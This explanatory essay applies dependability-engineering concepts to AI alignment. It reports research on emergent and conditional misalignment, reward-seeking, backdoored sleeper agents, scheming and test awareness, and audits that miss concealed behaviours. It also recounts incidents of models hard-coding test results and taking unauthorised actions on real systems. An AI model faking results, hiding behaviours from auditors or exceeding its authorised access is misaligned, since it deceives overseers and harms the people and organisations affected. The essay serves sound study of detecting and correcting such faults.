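# Fault removal and fault tolerance as approaches to aligning advanced AI

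## Faults, errors, failures and four ways to deal with them

Engineers can make computing systems dependable by finding and correcting their faults (fault removal) or by designing them to work properly despite the faults that will remain (fault tolerance). Designers of aircraft controls and railway signalling have long used both strategies. Similarly, some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers try to give an AI system the right dispositions, while others assume that some wrong dispositions will survive and try to limit the harm they can do.

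Most of this research concerns language models, programs that take in text (and now often images or sound) and produce text in reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that such models "learn from data rather than being explicitly programmed". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, first until the model predicts existing text well and then until its answers and actions score well by some measure that the developers have chosen. An AI agent is a model that can also make plans, use tools, create files, and work through a task of many steps with little or no human oversight. Misalignment is a disposition of an AI system to pursue ends, or act in ways, that its developers did not intend. Scheming is misalignment in which a model deliberately hides its aims in order to keep or advance them. Interpretability is research into the computations inside a trained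 model, which might let a developer check a disposition directly instead of inferring it from behaviour.

Some definitions of misalignment are broader than others. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They count a system as misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. If an agent burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, they class that as a mistake rather than misalignment. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is broader and includes conflict with human values and norms.

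### The chain from fault to failure

A joint committee of two professional bodies began to standardise the vocabulary of dependable computing in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the best-known version. It starts from service, which is what a system does as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what the system is there to do. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal or external state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

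Faults, errors and failures form a chain. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition, called the activation pattern, makes it active and it produces an error. The error may spread as the computation continues, with one wrong state causing another. If it reaches the interface where users receive the service, a failure occurs. A component's failure is in turn a fault in any system that contains or relies on that component, so the chain starts again in that system.

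In the 2004 scheme, the fault always comes before the error, but other standards order the terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a 2017 international standard in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes first.

Suppose a coding agent has learned a tendency to fake test results. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how developers reward coding agents, explains how such a tendency can arise. In training on software tasks, agents are usually rewarded when their code passes a set of tests. Tests are imperfect, so some wrong solutions pass, and training then reinforces whatever behaviour produced them. The agent may then try to pass the tests without solving the task when an honest solution is hard. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks,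 lists expected answers written directly into the program as one sign of this behaviour.

The tendency is the fault. It stays dormant when someone asks the agent to rename a variable, and the agent does so properly. Suppose a shop then asks the agent for a routine to calculate shipping charges. If the task is difficult and the agent can see the tests, the fault becomes active, and the agent writes a routine that returns the right charge for the three orders in the tests and wrong charges for any other. That routine, delivered with a clean test report, is an error in the shop's software, meaning a wrong state that has not yet harmed anybody.

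Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may never become a failure. The first is redundancy in the system's structure. A reviewer might run the routine on fresh orders, or an older routine might happen to calculate the charges anyway, which would be unplanned redundancy. The second is the system's behaviour. The software might never call the routine, or a programmer might overwrite it the following week. Otherwise, the error leads to a failure in which customers pay the wrong charges.

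The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter more here than they do for ordinary software. A programmer can usually point to the line that causes a conventional bug, but a developer generally infers a model's disposition from its behaviour and may be unable to locate it in the parameters. The definition still covers such a disposition, since it requires only a cause that somebody judges or supposes to exist. But when an agent stops faking results after an attempted fix, it remains unclear whether the tendency is gone or only dormant. Large conventional programs have a milder form of this problem, because most of their remaining development faults are what Avižienis and colleagues call "elusive", with activation conditions so intricate and rare that engineers struggle to reproduce them.

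The 2004 scheme also sorts faults by origin. A tendency that training introduces by accident is a non-malicious development fault. But scheming, in which the model itself works to hide the fault, doesn't fit neatly into any of the classes.

A system can fail sometimes and still be dependable. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". In their grading, a minor failure, such as a few wrong shipping charges, does about as much harm as correct service does good. A catastrophic failure does orders of magnitude more harm, or so much that the two can't be meaningfully compared. Shah and colleagues write about the catastrophic end of this scale, incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity, where waiting to observe a failure before dealing with its cause is not an option.

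### Four means and two ways to group them

The 2004 taxonomy lists four means of achieving dependability. Fault prevention keeps faults from being introduced, for instance through programming languages that rule out whole classes of mistakes. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults. Engineers verify whether the system has the required properties, diagnose and correct any faults, then verify again because a correction can introduce new faults. Fault tolerance avoids failures despite faults, by detecting errors and recovering from them. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults there are, how often they will become active and what the consequences will be.

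Coverage is the term for how well these efforts work. A safeguard's coverage is the probability that it works, given that a fault has acted. A test's coverage is how well its situations represent those the system will meet in real use.

Avižienis and colleagues group the four means in two ways. The first grouping puts prevention and removal under fault avoidance, which aims for a system free of faults, and tolerance and forecasting under fault acceptance, which aims to live with a system that has them. The second puts prevention and tolerance under provision, which builds the ability to deliver a service that people can trust, and removal and forecasting under analysis, which builds confidence in that ability. Removal fits under analysis, even though it changes the system, because a verification that finds no faults is evidence of that ability.

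AI safety work fits into this scheme roughly as follows.

| Means | Grouping | AI safety work | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Avoidance, provision | Alignment training: data, oversight and rewards chosen so as not to teach bad dispositions | Training with tests that faked results do not pass |
| Removal | Avoidance, analysis | Audits, adversarial testing and interpretability, followed by retraining | Checking its work on altered inputs, then correcting the tendency |
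| Tolerance | Acceptance, provision | Containment: monitoring, restricted access, sandboxes, human approval, shutdown | Independent review before release, and a way back to the old version |
| Forecasting | Acceptance, analysis | Evaluations of what a model can do and tends to do, and estimates of risk | Estimating how often it will fake results in real use, and at what cost |

When AI researchers contrast "removing" misalignment with containing it, they mostly use "removing" to mean avoidance. Much of alignment training is prevention, because it shapes a disposition before anyone has found a fault to remove. Prevention and removal are also hard to separate in language models. If a developer trains a model on text full of deceit and then trains it to be honest, the later training can fairly be described as removing a fault from an intermediate model or as preventing one in the finished product.

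Evaluations are just as hard to classify. Testing is part of fault removal when it is done to find faults for someone to correct, and part of fault forecasting when it is done to estimate how the system will behave in service. Test inputs for forecasting need to resemble real use. Developers often use the same results for both purposes.

Shah and colleagues organise their plan in much the same way without using the dependability terms. Their first line of defence is to train an aligned model, through better oversight and training on cases where the model would otherwise go wrong. Their second line treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might turn against the firm, and restricts and monitors what it can do. They support both lines with stress tests and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. These belong to analysis.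 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, divides the field into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Risk assessment is largely forecasting, development combines prevention with removal, and control is close to tolerance.

Engineers have not always agreed that fault tolerance should apply to design faults. It was first used to deal with hardware that breaks, and some thought design faults should be removed instead. In *Tolerance of Design Faults*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues (2011) describe avoidance as the ideal of "getting it right the first time". They call this laudable but hard to guarantee with enough confidence in any non-trivial system whose failure would have extremely serious consequences. For such systems, they argue,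 it is reasonable to assume that design faults remain and to complement avoidance with acceptance. The flight control computers of the Airbus A320, for example, each run two differently designed programs and cut off their own output when the two disagree. This precedent matters for AI because a misaligned disposition is much more like a design fault than a worn part, in that it is present from the start in every copy of the model.

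### Faults in the specification

Avižienis and colleagues define failure relative to a system's intended function rather than its written specification, because the specification can also be wrong. It may leave something out, misstate what people wanted or rest on an unwarranted assumption. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, accordingly says a system can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe its function. Casper and colleagues match these two causes to verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?").

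It is hard to say which route led to the coding agent's failure. If its instructions were to make the tests pass, hard-coded answers comply with them, so the fault would lie in the instructions and the tests, and the fix would be to write better ones. If any competent reader would have understood the instructions as a request for working software, the fault lies in the agent's disposition, and better tests on this one project would not remove it. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the first kind of fault can cause the second, because tests that accept wrong solutions during training reinforce the habit of producing them.

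For a shipping calculator somebody could, with patience, write a complete specification. For general-purpose AI there is good reason to doubt that anybody can. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, names three obstacles:

- a normative one: people disagree about what the target should be, and instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are all candidates;
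- an epistemic one: what people do is incomplete evidence of what they want, and nobody knows all the consequences of an action;
- a dynamic one: the target changes over time, and widespread use of AI may itself change it.

Großmann argues that if developers used principles drawn from a fair process instead of agreed values, they would only move the problem to defining a fair process.

Großmann also objects to inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and transformers later caused severe harm. Judged by its results, that system would count as misaligned, even though it was not misaligned by anything that people knew or wanted in 2000. Großmann therefore wants the target fixed in advance. This is compatible,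 despite an apparent conflict, with the view of Avižienis and colleagues that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable", so long as one distinguishes faults from failures. People can tell in hindsight that the service went wrong, but that alone does not show which fault was responsible. The fault could lie in the model's disposition, the specification, the safeguards or the people who relied on the result.

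Großmann's paper weakens the mapping less than its title suggests. Großmann grants that developers can specify narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions, and a rule like "do not fake test results" is clear enough for an auditor to look for breaches. But without a complete specification for the whole model, nobody can show that all its faults are gone, because nobody can list everything that would count as a fault. This is a bigger problem for avoidance than for acceptance, since a containment measure needs only an account of what must not happen. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, favour external checks on AI over attempts to align it, but concede that correctness for general-purpose agents is not easy to specify or check.

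A specification can also be faulty because it demands too much. Avižienis and colleagues cite the Advanced Automation System (AAS), a planned replacement for air traffic control in the United States. The original requirement allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, which a new contract in 1994 raised to five minutes. The project's collapse wasted $1.5 billion, and the paper blames organisational incompetence as well as the excessive requirement. A demand for perfect alignment might be a fault of the same class. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), writing about robots that keep learning after release, argue that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice because it is unclear who may choose the values, the values conflict, they change, and engineers may be unable to encode them in full. They want developers to aim for a remaining risk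 that is limited, justified and open to reassessment, much as the builder of a playground knows that children will fall and puts soft ground under the climbing frame. Their argument against promising perfection still leaves a need for alignment work, because the risk they want to limit is what remains after that work is done.

### Where the system ends

Suppose a monitor catches the coding agent faking a result, the operator withdraws the routine, and the developer retrains the model until the tendency no longer shows. If the system is the model alone, the retraining is fault removal of the kind Avižienis and colleagues call corrective maintenance, but if the system is the whole service, including the monitor, operator and developer, the same retraining is part of how the service tolerated a fault. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from tolerance by the participation of an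 external agent, such as a repairman, and note that a repair becomes tolerance once the repairman counts as part of a larger system.

Better tests in training likewise count as fault removal for the training process and as fault prevention for the model it produces.

One can keep moving the boundary outwards. Casper and colleagues made societal resilience a separate area of research in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. This area includes faster repair of vulnerable infrastructure and better response to incidents. At that scale, a company's entire AI service, including its safeguards, is one component, and its failure is a fault that the rest of society has to tolerate. So a claim that a laboratory spends too much on removal or too little on tolerance has no definite meaning until we know which system it refers to.

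### Why the means work only in combination

Avižienis and colleagues treat the four means as goals that people can rarely if ever fully reach, because people design and analyse imperfectly. Prevention lets some faults through, so removal is needed. Removal misses some faults and introduces others, and bought-in components bring their own, so somebody has to forecast what remains. As people depend more heavily on the system, they need tolerance as well. Tolerance mechanisms are also designed by people, so engineers must search them for faults too, along with the tools they use to build and search. They conclude that the best way to achieve a dependable system is to use all four means together, preferably at every step of design and construction.

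The argument applies to AI with little change. The monitor watching a coding agent is often a language model too, and someone has to train and test it. Shah and colleagues describe trials in which a team has a model attempt harm, or a harmless stand-in for it, to see whether the safeguards hold. Dependability engineers have long used a similar method called fault injection, in which they deliberately put faults into a system to test the mechanisms meant to tolerate them.

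Hardly anyone in the AI debate argues for using only one of the four means. Shah and colleagues think that good oversight and robust training could be sufficient in principle, but they add containment because they expect gaps in practice. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers were combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. This is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe its spread as a concession that no single technique guarantees safety.

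Bloomfield and Rushby dissent most sharply. They hold that aligning opaque models is intractable, and they urge the field to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and to engineer systems that use AI safely. Yet in the same short paper they call improving the model by internal tuning "welcome and necessary", if insufficient. Their longer study, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), does not treat the two strategies as mutually exclusive either. Across the two papers, their dispute is about emphasis. They object to relying on alignment and to the share of attention, money, people and computing power it gets.

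In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, the right balance among the four means depends on which attributes matter most for the system in question, and the taxonomy gives no formula for finding it. Some of these attributes conflict. For example, a system that shuts down at every sign of trouble is safer but less available. A company that wants its coding agent to work all night and a laboratory that fears a catastrophe could therefore accept every definition in the taxonomy and still divide their budgets differently.

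## Finding and correcting misalignment in the model

Fault removal is a loop of verification, diagnosis, correction and renewed verification. Avižienis and colleagues call the last step nonregression verification because it checks that the correction has not broken something that used to work.

Verification can be static or dynamic. In static verification, engineers study the system without running it, for instance by inspecting its code or proving theorems about it. In dynamic verification, they run it, usually on chosen test inputs. Both are easy enough for the shipping routine. A colleague who reads it will see the three hard-coded charges and can replace them, but this kind of reading will not reveal the tendency that led the coding agent to write them.

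Each step therefore takes a different form for a neural network. Behavioural tests serve as dynamic verification. Interpretability is the closest equivalent to static verification, though researchers usually have to run the model to record the internal activity they examine. Diagnosis means tracing a behaviour to the training data that produced it or to internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Correction nearly always means retraining, which adjusts many parameters at once and can unintentionally change other behaviour.

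### How faults get past prevention

Developers would have little need to find and correct misalignment if they could recognise in advance which data will teach a bad disposition. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied reason to doubt that they can. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind.

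Later work makes the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on twelve open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to subtract the damage that any fine-tuning does. On their main benchmark, each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another model scored the results from 0 to 10. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models did so in both of two training runs, and three more did in one run. But both models that did so consistently had more than 200 billion parameters, and susceptibility rose with size (a correlation of 0.67), so the low count gives little reassurance about large models.

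More encouragingly, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was still aligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. But a copy counted as safe when the tests found no statistically significant difference, which does not show that there was none. And under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of the other large model behaved much like the fully trained one.

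*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. In its first experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of this recovery was an artefact of the lengths of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the experimenters could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. A developer who had stopped at the first result would have attributed the recovery to the wrong cause and might have shipped a repair that did not last.

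Screening the data is not enough either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Who can tell whether an answer is right?

Most verification of language models involves putting them in situations and judging what they do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses an automated audit for broad coverage. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the method, an investigator model tests the target model in 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator plays the users and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. A separate judge model then scores the target on roughly 30 dimensions, covering areas such as safety, honesty and character.

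Such an audit depends on being able to decide whether a test output is right, which Avižienis and colleagues call the oracle problem. In conventional engineering, testers can usually compare the output with the specification, a prototype, or a second program written to the same specification. The shop, for example, can work out the correct shipping charges by hand. Nobody has a complete specification for how a general-purpose model should behave, so a person or a model has to judge its outputs.

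Schreiber and Goldstein tested the judges in their own experiment. When two models scored the same hundred completions, they agreed only moderately (0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The main judge gave identical scores 94 per cent of the time when it saw an answer again, but this consistency does not show that its scores were right. In this experiment a person could still arbitrate. For example, one prompt asked the model to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

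Arbitration gets harder as the model's work becomes more complex. A reviewer who can check forty lines of code may miss a subtle flaw in forty thousand, and a model that has more knowledge than its reviewer can make errors that the reviewer can't detect. The same problem affects training. Dung and Mai point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training, relies on the assumptions that the raters can recognise good performance and that the reward model, a program trained to imitate them, accurately represents their preferences. If the raters can't tell correct answers from convincing but wrong ones, the training will reward both.

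Researchers have proposed several ways to help a weak judge supervise a stronger system. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human, on the assumption that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker systems can manage, and the combined result is used to train a stronger system. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models directly on the labels of weaker supervisors, and the strong models outperformed their supervisors on some tasks but not all. Dung and Mai also describe replacing the human raters with a model that applies written principles. This makes feedback cheaper and more plentiful, but the evaluator may start from the same model as the system it is grading.

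A better judge wouldn't dispose of the problem entirely, because a model can learn to attend to the judge instead of the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, set out to measure this. They trained two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards some feature f, such as a particular way of writing a loop, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

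grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, leadership wants not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, leadership wants f).

If the first copy uses the feature in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 60 percentage points and the model is following the grader. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

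The gap tended to grow across several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. Højmark and colleagues then repeated the measurement with honesty in place of coding style. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise to its supervisor depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The run trained for capabilities, before any safety training, so the result is about what such training encourages, not about the model OpenAI released. As a check on the method, they measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its reward, and its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A reward-seeking model can pass an alignment test for the same reason it passes any other test, so the oracle may be correct about each answer and still be misleading about the model's disposition.

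### Blind audits for planted faults

Researchers can avoid the oracle problem in an experiment by planting the fault themselves, since they then know what an auditor ought to find. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this, and gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that result alongside a less favourable one by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

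Such human audits are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't be blind again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and built 56 target models from an open 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are mild, such as growing steadily more peppy as a conversation goes on. Others include secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and, like the coding agent, hard-coding the answers to tests. The researchers also trained the targets not to confess. The auditing agent, a small Claude model, could write up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) while investigating. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right.

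| Tool or target | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best tool: a helper model writes many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Easiest targets, average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest targets, average over tools | 22.2% |

The easiest targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest had learned from demonstrations and were then penalised in training for confessing, and for these no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. We don't know which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely. Allowing the auditor ten guesses is also generous. But the auditor was a weak model by the standards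 of late 2026, and a stronger one might make much better use of the same tools.

Interpretability tools helped less in these trials than their advocates would hope. On the easiest targets, tools that read or altered internal activity raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but on the most concealment-resistant ones they slightly lowered it. One case shows why. The agent used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, on the target that hard-coded tests. It found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, which is very close to the fault. But the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never formed the right hypothesis from this evidence.

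Anthropic has run a similar trial on its actual release procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent examine five models, three of which the team had trained to sabotage the company. The auditors identified all three and flagged neither of the benign ones. However, the sample was small, and the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The trial supports confidence that the audit would catch crude sabotage, but leaves open whether it would catch a model that conceals what it is doing.

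### Diagnosing a failure that has happened

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to diagnose faults it had not planted. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Counting the cases was difficult. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then filtered about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained, and found no other case as serious.

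A separate incident occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both sets of incidents, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

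Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two tendencies of the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks, but evidently had not managed to remove them. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, that reward misaligned behaviour. This approach looks for the source of the fault in the training data instead of treating its symptoms.

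Avižienis and colleagues observe that engineers usually use a workaround or patch to isolate a design fault in a running system before removing the fault. The Institute no longer enables internet access by default in this kind of test, a change that took effect much sooner than retraining could have.

Diagnosis through internal features is also moving from research into release procedures. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each audit transcript for particular internal states. A judge scored each state from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Such a score comes closer to identifying a cause than a behavioural score can. But the judge is again a model, and researchers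 disagree about how stable such internal signatures are. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which misaligned activity lies along a single shared direction inside the model, whereas *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of any lasting signature.

### Correction by retraining

The classic warning about retraining is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in models, making them misbehave if and only if the prompt contained a particular trigger. According to Dung and Mai, the backdoor could survive a combination of feedback training, fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the backdoor, the experiment did not show that ordinary training would produce such a fault.

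Dubiński and colleagues have since found something similar without planting a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The misalignment almost disappeared on the standard questions. But when they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training data, 0.41 per cent of the answers were misaligned. This rate is low, but it was zero for GPT-4o without the fine-tuning. A developer who had run only the standard tests would have concluded that the fault was gone.

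Diluting the bad data hid the fault more thoroughly. Models trained on one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths good conversation showed close to zero misalignment on the standard questions, but under the coding instruction it reached 22 per cent for GPT-4o and 31 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. This model answered normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but gave a misaligned answer 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

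The third remedy that Dubiński and colleagues tested is inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its released models. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested or acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of its own character. This remedy too worked on standard tests but left triggers behind. In one set-up, the inoculating instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. One of the phrases that later brought back the unwanted persona was an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples that included its reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

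These experiments are small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge, and all three remedies reduced harm. In dependability terms, though, the remedies mostly narrowed the fault's activation pattern. Making the fault dormant in more situations is useful, but it doesn't remove the fault, and a clean test report looks the same whether the fault is dormant or removed.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, together made the best-known attempt to train out scheming itself. They used covert actions as a measurable stand-in for scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers taught two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting, because simply punishing covert actions might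 teach a model to be more careful about getting caught. The principles prohibit covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse and escalate when it can't comply.

The training covered a narrow set of situations, but the tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. On conversations representative of ChatGPT's real use, deception fell much less, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods, so they can't be compared directly, and says it does not fully understand the gap.

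Some of the thirtyfold fall in covert actions may reflect better recognition of tests instead of better dispositions, but nobody knows how much. After the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. When the researchers removed this thought from its reasoning, o3 took more covert actions, and it took fewer when they inserted the thought. This diagnosis required reading the models' reasoning, and it will stay possible only while developers avoid training models to make their reasoning look good.

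Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) tests anti-scheming training on a planted goal. The researchers first trained o4-mini to have the goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the anti-scheming training. The training suppressed the goal in most situations, but determined probing still found cases where the model violated its principles to pursue it. The planted goal did not include resistance to retraining, so a model that recognized the retraining and feigned compliance might have kept more of the goal. Apollo Research concludes that the current method is not sufficient for future models.

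### Verifying again

A correction also has to persist through later training. When OpenAI and Apollo gave the corrected o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, and it began to treat the principles slightly more like suggestions. The rate was still far below the original 8.7 per cent. The developer would not have noticed the change without repeating the tests, which is why nonregression verification is needed.

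The large developers now find and correct misalignment between one model and the next. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) found in earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Astra never did so in this test, while Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time.

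A test modelled on a known failure is the right way to check a repair, but it can't show much about other kinds of failure. Apollo Research, which also examined Astra, found low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests but said that, given the model's test awareness, they "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by the news outlet Transformer. One clear regression is that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information, according to OpenAI's overview, so the next fault may be harder to diagnose.

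In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated behavioural audit. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was a slight regression on the same audit's measure of overall misaligned behaviour. Each new model goes through new training, and corrections made to the last one do not automatically carry over.

Anthropic's formal safety argument allows for faults that its audits might miss. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rates unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely", based partly on its alignment assessment and partly on experience with earlier models. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report claims instead that the expected harm is low, and much of the case rests on mitigation. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.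 The experiments with fishing trips and Python formatting suggest that this concern is justified.

### Is misalignment just a bug?

An argument from the verification of chips and self-driving cars gives more reason for optimism about the loop. According to this argument, many alignment failures have the structure of ordinary bugs. Either the developers asked for the wrong thing and the system did it, or the training examples fit both the intended rule and some proxy for it. Suppose that, in the coding agent's training, the tasks with a human reviewer also happened to be the hard ones. The developers wanted the agent to check its work when the task is hard, but it might learn to check its work when a reviewer is present. It would appear to behave correctly until someone gave it a hard task with no reviewer.

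Verification engineers do this with a method called coverage-driven verification. They list the dimensions along which situations vary, generate tests across the combinations, and track which ones they have tried. If difficulty and review are separate dimensions, the untested combination shows up as a gap in coverage. Testing it reveals the fault, and training on it breaks the false association. This might not catch a model that recognises tests and adapts to them, but the argument is that removing the ordinary faults leaves fewer innocent explanations for any odd behaviour that remains.

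Much of the evidence fits the fault-removal approach. Early stopping prevents most of the emergent misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein observed, so they call it an avoidable artefact of training. Conditional misalignment also looks like a gap in test coverage, since a tester who had combined the standard questions with different output formats would have found it. The drop from 48 per cent to zero on OpenAI's scope test is what one hopes to see after a bug fix.

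The hard part is drawing the map. Output format is an obvious dimension once someone has reported that it matters, but few testers would have thought to include instructions that forbid the behaviour being tested. More bad data does not always make a fault easier to see. On some of the questions that Dubiński and colleagues asked, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. Every cell of the map also needs an oracle. A known bug in a neural network can also be much harder to fix than a known bug in a program. Two tendencies that Anthropic had already documented still contributed to real incidents.

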